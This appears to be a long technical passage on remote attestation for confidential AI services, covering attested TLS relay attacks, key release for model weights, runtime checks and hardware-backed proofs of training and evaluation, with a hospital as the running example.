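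*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes two programs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, another kind of TEE, that each compute the other's expected measurements. The programs don't need a third party to supply these values because their builds fix every dependency by hash.

For vendors that will not publish their source code, *Attestable Audit* (2026) adopts a method called an attestable build. A build program runs inside a TEE, hashes the private source code (*h*_S) and the build settings (*h*_C), compiles the software, and measures the result (*m*_B). The TEE then signs a report containing H(*h*_S, *h*_C, *m*_B). Outsiders must be able to obtain the build program, either as reproducible open source or as a published binary. The hospital learns that source code with the hash *h*_S produced the software on its server, but not what that code does.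 If an auditor reads the code under a confidentiality agreement and publishes *h*_S, the hospital can rely on the auditor's judgment. Customers learn much less from a vendor that publishes only measurements. They can confirm that they all run the same release, but they learn nothing about how it behaves.

Even good reference values soon go out of date. A new kernel changes the value in a run-time register, so the verifier has to accept both the old and new values while the operator updates its servers. If nobody removes the old value once the update is done, the operator can go back to a kernel with a known vulnerability and still pass the check.

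Whoever keeps the list of reference values can approve any software. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that runs a system also maintains the list, and prefers a regulator or another independent body. Bicakci would also have the agency sign the values in advance and place them in a transparency log, so that it cannot rewrite its policy after a dispute. Spina and colleagues let the platform's vendor set the values for the kernel and monitoring tools, so that a dishonest employee of the customer cannot approve a tampered kernel. But the hospital would need a vendor other than the cloud operator it distrusts.

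### Apple's public log of server software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, shows how a company can publish its reference values. Its servers, which use Apple's own chips, handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records the measurements of each production release in a public transparency log, and a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in that log. Apple would therefore have to log even a release made to spy on one person, and anyone could notice it there.

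Apple has committed to publishing the software images within 90 days of the log entry. Researchers can download an image, run it in a virtual machine on a Mac with Apple silicon, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify or debug the software. They can also check that the log's history is consistent. But Apple has released source code for only some security-critical components, so researchers must study the rest in compiled form. They also cannot examine the servers that process real requests.

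A device may therefore use a release weeks before any outsider has seen the image. The log makes it likely that someone would eventually discover a malicious release, which gives Apple a strong reason not to deploy one. But it does not protect the first users. Apple also designs the chips that sign the measurements, and the log does not protect against a false signature from that hardware.

### Who does the checking

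Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs Cohere's language models in confidential virtual machines. Customers connect through a proxy, a program on their own computers that checks the server before sending anything. The service uses both the background-check model, in which the customer receives the raw evidence, and the passport model, in which the server presents a signed verdict.

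| | Servers with AMD SEV-SNP | Servers with Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Background check | Passport |
| Who checks the processor's evidence | The proxy on the customer's computer | Intel Trust Authority |
| How the customer knows it is recent | The proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the server's encryption key | The signed verdict, or token, expires after a few minutes |
| Where the expected values come from | Signed releases that the proxy downloads | The same releases, registered with Intel |
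| Outside service involved | NVIDIA's, for the GPU | Intel's |

The passport model leaves the customer less to do, but the customer still has to check more than the token's signature. A token from Intel can list policies that the server did not satisfy, so a program that checked only the signature might accept a server that had failed. Cohere calls a non-empty list of matched policies the most important thing to look for.

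Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that customers can check using only the chip maker's certificates from evidence that passes through a service run by the cloud provider or the chip maker. They do not rank the two, since customers have different needs. The hospital should rule out the cloud provider's service because it does not trust the operator. Intel's service requires less additional trust, since Intel already certifies the processor's keys. But the hospital would also have to trust the people and computers that run the service, and an outage could stop the service from producing letters. Intel offers proof that its verification service ran unmodified code inside SGX, but this proof also relies on Intel's hardware.

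A hospital that runs its own verifier doesn't depend on these services, but it must refresh the lists, replace reference values and update the verifier. In August 2026 Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in its verification library, which could return too little detail for a customer to judge a server's security. An earlier fault left some advisories off the list the library returns, so a hospital that rejected servers by advisory number could have accepted a server it meant to exclude. The overall status was still correct.

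A hospital with security specialists should probably run its own verifier. One without them would be safer using Intel's service with a strict policy than running a verifier it neglects. Cohere's proxy falls between these options. It runs the checks on the hospital's computer, but Cohere wrote both the proxy and the server software, so the hospital should have someone inspect both. Cohere says its server software is open source and reproducible, which an independent expert can test by rebuilding the software.

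### Checking again while the server runs

Asking for a new quote every minute is of limited help in detecting an intruder, who may leave both MRTD and the run-time registers unchanged. MRTD never changes after launch, and the run-time registers change only when software records something new.

Spina and colleagues therefore add evidence about the running system, collected every 60 seconds by default. Software inside the virtual machine checks whether anyone has changed the kernel's table of system calls, which modules the kernel has loaded, which programs have started, and which outside addresses they have contacted. Another component, inside the protected environment or next to it, compares the results with the expected values. Only a signed verdict of PASS, ALERT or FAIL leaves the machine, because the raw evidence may run to gigabytes and contain private data. After a FAIL, the customer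 should withdraw the server's keys and replace the virtual machine instead of repairing it.

An intruder might block these verdicts or resend an old PASS. In the draft, every message carries a number so that repeats can be detected, and silence counts as a failure after twice the reporting interval. The draft also recommends that the short-lived credentials a server uses to identify itself to other services last no more than two to three times that interval.

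From these settings, the hospital can work out how long an intruder might go on reading records. In this illustrative example, the server needs a token to read them and can renew it only while its latest verdict is PASS. The interval is 60 seconds, the silence limit is 120 seconds, and each token lasts 180 seconds. The intruder breaks in just after a successful check, and the server renews its token at the last possible moment:

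longest exposure = time until the hospital stops issuing tokens + token lifetime

| What happens after the break-in | Hospital stops issuing tokens | Intruder loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The next check fails and the hospital cancels all tokens | After 60 seconds | After 60 seconds |
| The next check fails and existing tokens run out | After 60 seconds | After 240 seconds |
| The intruder blocks the verdicts and existing tokens run out | After 120 seconds | After 300 seconds |

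If we ignore network delays, the break-in goes undetected for at most two minutes, and the intruder has access for at most five. If the checks were hourly and these limits grew in proportion, access could last five hours. On a server that reads ten patient records a minute, the intruder could see up to 50 records in five minutes, or 3,000 in five hours.

These limits hold only if the checks can detect the intrusion. According to the draft, its basic kernel checks miss some ways of redirecting kernel functions, and its monitoring misses attacks that change only data or send records out through a permitted connection. An intruder who controls the kernel might falsify the results of the checks, unless the checking software runs at a higher privilege level than the kernel, as AMD's processors allow.

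Replacing the model's weights in memory would probably also go unnoticed. The draft describes a check of the weights when the server decrypts them but none after that, so the five-minute limit would not apply. Restarting the server every night would limit such tampering to a day, because the weights would be reloaded and verified, though the intruder could return through the same flaw.

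## Tying the report to the connection and to secret keys

An approved server can pass all nine checks while the hospital is connected to a different machine. The report shows that the approved server, somewhere, answered a recent request. Before sending patient records, the hospital also needs to know that this server is at the other end of its connection.

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts web connections, and attested TLS combines a TLS connection with an attestation report from the server. In 2026 researchers showed that several products don't bind the report tightly enough to the connection.

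### Relay, replay and diversion

In a relay attack, an attacker's machine sits between the hospital and the approved server. The cloud operator is well placed to carry out this attack because it controls the network.

1. The hospital connects to the attacker's machine, taking it for the approved server, and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker opens its own connection to the approved server and passes on the nonce.
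3. The approved server returns a genuine report containing that nonce.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the hospital.
5. The hospital finds nothing wrong and sends the patient records to the attacker.

The nonce check catches a replay attack, in which the attacker reuses an old report, but it doesn't catch relaying, because the relayed report is new.

In a diversion attack, the client's connection ends at a compromised machine instead of the server it meant to reach. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes the problem to a focus on the software's integrity rather than the server's location. The compromised machine may run a copy of the approved software and have its own report, so the client cannot tell the two machines apart by their measurements. An ordinary website certificate helps because it names the server's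 owner. For this reason, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) recommends using certificates and attestation together.

### Attestation before, during and after the handshake

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. In the current version, TLS 1.3, it usually goes as follows:

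1. The client sends a message called ClientHello, which contains a random value and a number gˣ calculated from a secret *x*.
2. The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its own random value and gʸ. Both sides can now calculate the shared secret gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot.
3. The server sends its certificate, which contains a public key. It then signs the messages so far with the matching private key, in a message called CertificateVerify.
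4. Each side sends a Finished message to confirm that both saw the same exchange.

The server can produce its report before, during or after these steps. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, list the attacks they know of for each choice.

| Timing | What the server does | Known attacks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Gets a report in advance and presents it to clients | Replay and diversion |
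| During the handshake | Gets a new report and sends it with its certificate | Relay and diversion |
| After the handshake | Sends a report over the finished connection | None listed |

Sheffer and colleagues point out two practical advantages of attesting during the handshake. The TLS software handles the attestation, so programmers need not change their applications, and a client knows the server's state as soon as the connection opens. If attestation happens afterwards, the application itself has to hold back sensitive data until the report passes. If the hospital's program sends a record too early, it can't take the record back, even if the report then fails.

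On the other hand, a server that can attest after the handshake can do so again an hour later on the same connection. The proposal by Sheffer and colleagues has no settled way for a server to attest again, and one of its options is to reconnect. Reconnecting would suit the hospital, which could open a new connection for each letter, better than a service whose connections last all day.

At a meeting in March 2026, Jonathan Hoyland of Cloudflare said that exported authenticators, the TLS feature behind the leading post-handshake proposal, do not link one report to the next. A client that received repeated reports would have no guarantee from the protocol that they came from the same device.

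### Three levels of binding

To stop a relay, the report has to match a secret shared only by the two ends of the hospital's own connection. Sardar and colleagues define three levels, based on which secret the report matches.

| Level | Secret | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret | gˣ and gʸ |
| 2 | Client's handshake key | The shared secret and the complete ClientHello and ServerHello |
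| 3 | Client's application key | The shared secret and every message up to the server's Finished |

At each level, the requirement has the same form. If the client accepts a report *e* on a connection with secret *s*, and the server produced *e* on a connection with secret *t*, then *s* = *t*. A protocol that reaches level 3 also reaches levels 2 and 1.

An example with small numbers shows how this defeats a relay. Let g be 5, and let each side keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

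| Connection | Client's side | Server's side | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to attacker | Secret 6, sends 8 | Secret 13, sends 21 | 18 |
| Attacker to approved server | Secret 3, sends 10 | Secret 15, sends 19 | 5 |

If the approved server puts a hash of its shared secret in the report, the report contains the hash of 5. The hospital hashes 18, sees that the hashes differ, and disconnects. The attacker could make the secrets equal by forwarding the hospital's 8 and the server's 19 unchanged, but then the attacker would not know the shared secret and could not read the records.

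Many products put the server's public key in the report instead, and the client compares it with the key in the certificate. This doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen the matching private key, because that key only signs the handshake and isn't used to calculate the shared secret. The attacker can choose its own secret, such as 13, sign the handshake with the stolen key, and attach the approved server's report. The public keys match, but the hospital has calculated its shared secret with the attacker.

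Level 3 protects the application key, which encrypts the patient records. A report sent during the handshake cannot achieve this level, because the application key depends on the server's Finished message, which the server sends after its certificate and report. Level 2 covers a key that encrypts only the client's Finished message, and the two sides derive that key before the server has proved its identity. Sardar and colleagues therefore consider level 2 insufficient.

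A report sent after the handshake can be tied to that particular connection. Both sides can calculate an exported value from the connection's secrets, and the server puts it in the report data. The hospital compares it with its own value, which would differ if an attacker were relaying traffic between two separate connections. As with the model's hash, the code that fills in the report data must be part of the measured software.

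### Seven mechanisms and a formal analysis

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven values that a server might put in its report data during the handshake. They presented the work at ESORICS, a European security conference, in September 2026. They used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. In its model, the attacker can read, block and alter network messages but cannot break the cryptography. They also let the attacker learn the server's TLS private key. They assumed that designers had already fixed diversion attacks, so any remaining failure would be a relay.

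| Value in the report | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce (the random value in ClientHello) | The attacker can forward it to the approved server |
| Separate attestation nonce | The attacker can forward it too |
| Early exporter | TLS derives it from ClientHello alone, so nothing in it comes from the server |
| Server's public key | Fails if the private key leaks |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Neither identifies the server |
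| Attestation nonce and public key | Fails if the private key leaks |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Fails if the private key leaks |

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that none of the seven reached even level 1. Some IETF participants have since reproduced the results, a few with their own models.

The proposed remedy would reach level 2 by adding a value derived from the handshake to the CertificateVerify message. Sardar (2025) earlier compared five possible changes to TLS. Only one, which combined a modified CertificateVerify with a new exported value, reached levels 1 and 2, and none reached level 3.

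### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

The flaw received a public identifier, CVE-2026-33697, on March 26, 2026. The entry concerns Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both Intel and AMD processors. No patch existed when the entry appeared.

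The severity is 7.5 out of 10, or "high". Sardar and colleagues compare this with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware flaws in TEEs and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores don't seem to support so strong a conclusion. Severity scores reflect both how much damage a successful attack would do and how easy it is, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates this attack as highly complex and as requiring local access. NVD's description says that the attacker must first extract the TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a similar attack. A hardware flaw with a lower score might be what lets the attacker extract the key.

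Sardar's group reported the problem privately in October 2025, and vendors responded over the following eleven months.

| Product | What happened in 2026 | Status in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack on February 27; issued an advisory on March 23 and two more, rated 9.1, on August 16 | Not among the systems named as still vulnerable |
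| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Issued an advisory on relay attacks, rated 7.4, on July 29 | Still vulnerable |
| Privasys | Confirmed the flaw on July 9 and 10; issued five advisories on September 3 and two on September 6 | Moved two of its code libraries to post-handshake attestation on September 4 |
| Meta's Private Processing | Changed the value in its report at some point between July and September | Still vulnerable |

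Private Processing is Meta's system for handling AI requests from WhatsApp on servers with TEEs. In the July analysis, its report contained only the client's TLS nonce, which an attacker could relay without stealing any key. An updated specification uses an attestation nonce and the server's public key, so an attacker would have to steal the private key as well. This account of Meta's system comes from the researchers who attacked it. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Private Processing in 2025 and missed the relay attack. One of its reviewers told Sardar that the firm had used no formal methods.

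Ordinary programming errors produced the highest scores. One of the August flaws in Cocos AI let its verifier accept an AMD report whose report data was empty or absent, and such a report does not identify any connection. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina had described a similar danger in *TLS and TEEs* when responding to the relay attack. Cocos AI turns off the standard certificate check and relies on its own code, so a mistake in that code could leave the connection unverified.

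### How much depends on a stolen key

Critics of the research focus on the leaked private key. At the March meeting, recorded in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm asked why the analysis considered only a leak of that key, when an attacker might get another one. Sardar replied that the leak might be brief, or the fault might lie in how someone supplied the key to the server. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, whose product was affected, gave Diffie–Hellman, the method behind the shared secret, as a counterexample to the idea that a leaked private key means losing everything.

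Miladinovic and colleagues write that Cocos AI's protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but acknowledge that a design should not depend entirely on one assumption. They add that an attacker would have to both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the connection. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract it before the hospital's program timed out.

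An attacker who can read a key from protected memory can perhaps read patient records there too, which makes the attack less alarming than its score suggests. But a private key can also leak without anyone breaking into the TEE. An administrator may create it elsewhere and copy it in, or two virtual machines restored from one snapshot may generate the same "random" key. If the key is valid for a year, an attacker who steals it can impersonate the server until it expires. The hospital should ask whether the server creates its TLS key inside the TEE and how often the key is replaced.

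Sheffer and colleagues, who include Mihalcea, defend attestation during the handshake with a different value. In simplified form, their server puts this in the report:

*b* = KDF(H(ClientHello || ServerHello), H(*pk*))

KDF is a standard function for deriving one value from others, and *pk* is the server's public key. Each side contributes new random material, so *b* is different for every connection. Sheffer and colleagues argue that *b* resists relays as well as an exported value does. Sardar and colleagues reply that *b* does not prevent relays because it contains no shared secret.

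The defence seems convincing when all the TLS software runs inside the TEE. An attacker with a stolen private key would need a report covering the attacker's own ServerHello, but the approved server would produce a report only for a ServerHello it sent. The defence is weaker when the TLS software runs outside the TEE, as the proposal allows, because a compromised host could have the TEE sign values the host chooses. Sheffer and colleagues answer that an approved TEE would first check the value against the key it holds. They also assume that the TEE generated the private key and never released it, and acknowledge that, without further safeguards, a client cannot detect a key generated elsewhere.

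Both sides have a proposal to promote. Sardar is a co-author of the one for attestation after the handshake. The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group, which is to standardise attested TLS, has chosen neither. Its charter forbids changing existing TLS messages or the way TLS derives keys. In January, Rescorla (2026) objected in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* that the first version of Sheffer's proposal broke this rule, but took no view on its security. The proposal was then revised. The rule also appears to exclude Sardar's remedy, which modifies CertificateVerify.

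In March the working group's chairs decided to settle the use cases before comparing solutions. Only 7 of the 26 participants who answered had read the latest version of Sheffer's proposal. An older proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn on July 23. By late September the group had adopted only the use-case document, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, and both rival proposals were still individual drafts.

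A hospital choosing a product now should prefer one that attests after the handshake and sends no records until the report passes. It should also check whether any equipment decrypts traffic between the client and the server. Many organisations send outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts and inspects it, and cloud providers often place a similar device in front of their servers. Ritz (2026) explains in *SEAT Proxies* that such a device creates two TLS connections with separate handshakes, so a report tied to one does not match the other. A correct client would reject the connection, and an administrator might then be tempted to turn off the check.

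### Releasing a key only to an approved server

The supplier can use attestation to protect its fine-tuned weights. In attestation-gated key release, the supplier delivers the weights in encrypted form, and a key service, or broker, hands over the decryption key only to a server whose report passes. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a system, which the company sells. For the hospital's model, the steps could be as follows:

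1. The supplier encrypts the 15 GB of weights with a key *K*, and the hospital copies the encrypted files to its rented server.
2. The supplier gives *K* to the broker, along with a policy listing the software that may receive it. The broker runs in its own confidential virtual machine.
3. The inference program on the hospital's server creates a new key pair in protected memory. It requests a quote whose report data covers the broker's nonce, the new public key and the GPU report.
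4. The broker checks the evidence and compares it with the policy.
5. The broker encrypts *K* with the server's new public key and sends the result.
6. The inference program recovers *K* and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

An attacker who relays the report in step 4 cannot recover *K*, because only the approved server has the private key needed to do so. If the broker instead sent *K* to whoever presented the report, the attacker would get the model.

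Under this arrangement, the hospital can no longer quantize the fine-tuned weights on its own computers, as it did earlier, because it does not have *K*. The supplier would have to deliver a quantized version or approve a program that quantizes the weights inside the TEE.

The policy is the hardest part to get right. Confidential AI runs its customers' programs on Kubernetes, which starts them in containers, or isolated packages of software, on a shared machine. The launch measurements cover that machine's operating system but not the containers, because nobody knows at launch which ones it will run. Two customers' containers on the same machine would therefore have the same report. A broker that checked only the launch measurements would give the supplier's key to any container on that machine, including one written to copy the weights.

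| What the policy requires | Who could obtain *K* |
|---|---|
| A genuine TEE with current firmware | Anyone who rents a suitable server, running any program |
| Also the right launch measurements | Any container on an approved machine |
| Also the right container image | The approved program, even if someone starts it with options that save the weights to an outside disk |
| Also the right start-up options | The approved program, started as the supplier intended |

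Even the last policy needs the debug and GPU checks described earlier. Writing a policy by hand for every release is error-prone, but automatically generated policies can also be wrong. On August 24, 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in Contrast, whose generated policies did not detect every substitution of a container image. If the supplier had relied on such a policy, someone could have swapped in another program and received the key.

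The supplier cannot take *K* back after releasing it. If it tightens the policy on Monday, a server that received *K* on Sunday can keep using the weights. The supplier can refuse to release *K* when the server next restarts, or encrypt the next version of the model with a new key, but anyone who has already copied *K* can still decrypt the old files.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) suggests using key release to secure connections as well. A service would attest each server and give a shared secret only to those that pass, and the servers would then use this secret to identify themselves. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this approach, and says it makes diversion impossible. That holds only while the secret stays inside the approved servers. An attacker who extracts it from one server can impersonate any of them until someone replaces the secret, whereas a stolen Cocos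 AI key works for only one connection.

The supplier's policy doesn't protect the patients either, since a program that keeps the weights safe could still leak their records. The hospital needs its own policy and should apply it before sending any records.

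## Attesting training, evaluation and individual answers

The hospital now has an encrypted connection to a server running approved software. It still has only the supplier's word that the model came from the agreed base model and medical text, and that it achieved the promised test score. Property attestation can back such statements with a hardware report.

### An operation, its inputs and its outputs

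Researchers proposed property attestation for ordinary computers in 2004. In that version, a trusted authority lists the software measurements that have a certain property, and a verifier looks up a machine's measurement on the list. For machine learning, as explained earlier, the property relates an operation *op* to its inputs *I* and its outputs *O*. In simplified form, the measured code that Chantasantitam and colleagues run inside the TEE puts this value in the quote's report data field:

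report data = H(*op* || challenge || H(*I*) || H(*O*))

Suppose *op* is fine-tuning. If the supplier trains on a cheaper dataset, H(*I*) is different. If it delivers a model from another run, the model does not match H(*O*). The supplier could write a program that enters false hashes, but the quote also contains that program's measurement, which would differ from the reference value.

The evidence shows which computation ran, but somebody still has to judge whether it was the right one. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. An attestation can confirm that the supplier used a particular program to do this. If the program has a bug, every hash still matches even though the patients have less protection than the hospital thinks.

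### Laminator, the first framework

Laminator was the first framework to produce such evidence with a TEE. It was a response to model cards, short documents in which developers themselves describe a model's training data, accuracy and limits. A dishonest developer can enter any figure, so Laminator produces the entries inside Intel SGX and signs them.

It uses four kinds of protected program, or enclave. One computes statistics about a dataset, such as the share of women in it. A second trains a model, a third measures accuracy, fairness or robustness, and a fourth runs the trained model on individual inputs. The verifier keeps a list of which enclave may attest to which property. Without that list, a supplier could write an enclave that outputs "accuracy: 99%" without measuring anything, and Intel's hardware would sign the result.

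For long computations, the added time was negligible. Training the largest image classifier took almost 11 hours, and hashing and attestation added 1.39 seconds. The overhead never exceeded 0.32% for training or 0.35% for accuracy tests. Single predictions had a much larger relative overhead. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to load and run, and measuring and attesting its prediction took another 29.67 milliseconds.

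Duddu and colleagues avoided most of this delay. The enclave creates a signing key when it starts, has the hardware attest that key once, and then signs each prediction with it. This cut the extra time for the smallest model to 0.88 milliseconds. Zero-knowledge proofs can support similar claims without trusted hardware, but they need far more computing.

Laminator could not handle a model like the hospital's. Its largest model had 14.7 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many, and the entire computation had to stay inside one SGX enclave on the main processor. A small image classifier took nearly 11 hours, and a language model would take far longer without a GPU. Laminator also reads each input file into protected memory and hashes it there. The Pile, a collection of training text, exceeds 800 GB, so training programs leave such data on disk and fetch records in random order.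 The supplier's host controls that disk and could change a record after Laminator hashes it but before the training program reads it.

### What PAL\*M attests

PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues presented in January 2026, addresses both problems. It runs in a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU and hashes records as the training program fetches them. It also defines properties for operations on language models.

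| Operation | Inputs hashed | Outputs hashed |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Original dataset | Processed dataset |
| Dataset statistic | Dataset | The statistic |
| Training | Network design, training set, settings, tokenizer | Trained model |
| Fine-tuning or quantization | Starting model, tokenizer, settings, type of change, and any dataset or adapter | Changed model |
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test set | Score |
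| Single answer | Request, model, tokenizer | Answer |
| Answer in a chat session | Request, model, tokenizer | Answer and the whole history of the session |

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a model without changing its original weights. Whenever a GPU is used, the evidence also includes the GPU's attestation token.

The definition for a single answer has no separate entry for the chat template or for settings such as how randomly the model chooses words. A changed template can contain a backdoor, so the hospital should check that the tokenizer hash or the virtual machine measurement covers the template.

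For the supplier's fine-tuning job, the protocol works as follows:

1. The host starts a virtual machine containing PAL\*M, and the TDX module measures it.
2. The party that wants the work done, called the initiator, sends the operation, a challenge and the inputs. For large files, it can send an address to download them from.
3. The host saves everything to disk. Nobody has to trust the host at this stage, because PAL\*M has not yet hashed anything.
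4. PAL\*M copies the inputs into protected memory, hashes them and runs the operation on the processor and GPU.
5. It hashes the outputs and obtains the GPU's token.
6. It puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes in the report data and requests a quote.
7. The initiator receives the quote, along with the outputs if they are not confidential, and can pass the quote to any verifier.

The hospital can check the quote without seeing any of the discharge letters in the training set. It compares the hashes with those in the contract, and the measurements of the virtual machine and GPU with their reference values.

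The supplier can also show the same quote to the hospital, an insurer and an inspector, even years later. Because none of them was there to send a nonce when the training ran, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a timestamp as the challenge for most operations. For single answers they prefer a nonce, because a provider could otherwise ask the model the same question many times and present only the best answer. The verifier would publish nonces that expire after a set time. It could also require proofs that cover a whole session, which would reveal earlier attempts in that session. A provider could still start a new session for each attempt, so the hospital would have to limit how many sessions can use the same nonce.

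Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif. They modeled the GPU and the virtual machine as a single unit, so their analysis does not cover whether an operator could switch GPUs partway through. The encrypted session between the GPU and the virtual machine is supposed to prevent such a switch.

### Hashing records in any order

An ordinary hash depends on order, so a dataset fetched in random order would give a different hash each time. PAL\*M instead uses a multiset hash, which is the same whatever the order. It hashes each record to a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime *q*:

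MSH = h(*d*₁) × h(*d*₂) × … × h(*d*ₙ) mod *q*

Take three records whose hashes are 5, 7 and 9, and let *q* be 101.

| Records fetched | Product | Remainder after dividing by 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9 | 315 | 12 |
| 9, 5, 7 | 315 | 12 |
| 5, 7, 10 (the host has altered one record) | 350 | 47 |

The virtual machine only has to store the running remainder, so the method needs almost no memory even for billions of records.

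With a modulus as small as 101, an attacker could easily hide the change. After altering the third record, the attacker would replace the second record, whose hash is 7, with one whose hash is 77, because 5 × 77 × 10 = 3,850, which again leaves a remainder of 12. About one text in a hundred has that hash, so rewording a discharge letter a few hundred times would probably produce one. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which is about 617 digits long.

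A much shorter prime would be enough to prevent this kind of guessing. The extra length protects against an attacker who would use discrete logarithms to turn the product into a sum, since combining many small changes to reach a chosen sum is easier than reaching a chosen product. Nobody knows a practical way to compute discrete logarithms for a well-chosen 2,048-bit prime on an ordinary computer.

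Ignoring order creates another weakness. If PAL\*M requests record 2 and then record 3, the host can swap them without changing the product. This lets the host control the order in which the model sees its training data, which can affect properties such as fairness. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the index it requested, h(*d*ᵢ || *i*), so a record returned for the wrong index gets a different hash.

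The method requires the operation to read every record exactly once. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for programs that use only part of a dataset, though it takes more work per record as the dataset grows.

An older provenance record from the supplier may contain an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the training set, which the hospital cannot compare directly with a multiset hash. PAL\*M can compute both hashes and attest that they come from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for one hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. At that rate, the whole collection would take a little over nine hours, but the supplier would need to do this only once for each dataset.

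### The cost of the measurements

On the TDX and H100 server described earlier, Chantasantitam and colleagues trained only one model from scratch, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They used LoRA, which trains only an adapter, to fine-tune three larger models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini (3.8 billion parameters).

The table shows some of their results. "From disk" means that PAL\*M hashed each record as it fetched it.

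| Task | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic on BookCorpus, from disk | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% |
| Same statistic, dataset in memory | 339.1 min | 339.2 min | 0.02% |
| Training GPT-2, from disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama, from disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 4.8% |
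| Testing Llama on multiple-choice questions, from disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% |
| Llama answering 50 questions | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% |

The paper's summary gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but two of the Llama results are slightly higher. The percentages are shares of the total time with PAL\*M, so they are smaller than the percentage increase over the original time. The BookCorpus statistic took 74% longer than it would have without PAL\*M.

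Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the operation. This hardly matters when fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but it matters more for the statistic, which needs only 3.75 milliseconds per record. Most of the extra time goes into multiplying numbers hundreds of digits long. A multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead by 47% in one test, but the tested version's running time varies between records, which could leak information about private data.

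The hospital's supplier can probably avoid the problem. A hundred thousand discharge letters of three kilobytes each come to 300 MB, and the prototype's virtual machine had 128 GB of memory. The supplier can load the whole set, hash it once in the ordinary way, and train on the copy in protected memory.

The supplier's fine-tuning job is therefore within the range that Chantasantitam and colleagues have tested, provided it uses LoRA or something similar. Training a large model from scratch is outside that range because it takes many machines, and their paper leaves distributed training to future work. Each machine could hash its own part of the data, and multiplying the hashes would give the hash of the whole set. Nobody has yet worked out how the verifier should handle a machine that fails or reports false results partway through.

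### Joining the proofs together

The hospital can learn little about a discharge letter from a proof of evaluation unless it knows that the evaluated model wrote the letter. It can establish this by matching hashes, as it did with the supplier's provenance records. In this invented example, the hashes are still 5b2c for the base model, a41f for the training set and c9d3 for the fine-tuned model.

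| Proof | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base model 5b2c, training set a41f | Model c9d3 |
| Evaluation | Model c9d3, test set 7e10 | 91% correct |
| Single answer | Model c9d3, request 2f6b | Letter d835 |

Because c9d3 appears in all three proofs, the hospital can conclude that the model that produced letter d835 came from the agreed base model and training set, and scored 91% on test set 7e10. Duddu and colleagues add certificates from outside organisations to such chains of proofs. For example, a medical association could certify that 7e10 is a sound test for discharge letters, which a TEE cannot determine.

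A dishonest supplier could still run the evaluation on thirty test sets and send only the best result, so the hospital should choose the test set and put its hash in the contract. If the supplier knows the test letters in advance, it could also include them in the training data, and the hashes a41f and 7e10 would not reveal the overlap. PAL\*M accepts new measuring scripts, so another attested operation could count the letters that occur in both sets, but someone would have to write and inspect that script. An exact comparison would miss letters that the supplier had reworded.

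### Changes after the hash

Every proof so far assumes that the model still matches its hash when it runs. PAL\*M hashes the weights in the virtual machine's memory, and the program then copies them to the GPU and answers questions, perhaps for hours. During that time, an intruder could replace the weights or redirect requests to another model. To redirect requests, the intruder only has to change the program's control flow, the order in which it carries out its instructions, so every weight would still match its hash.

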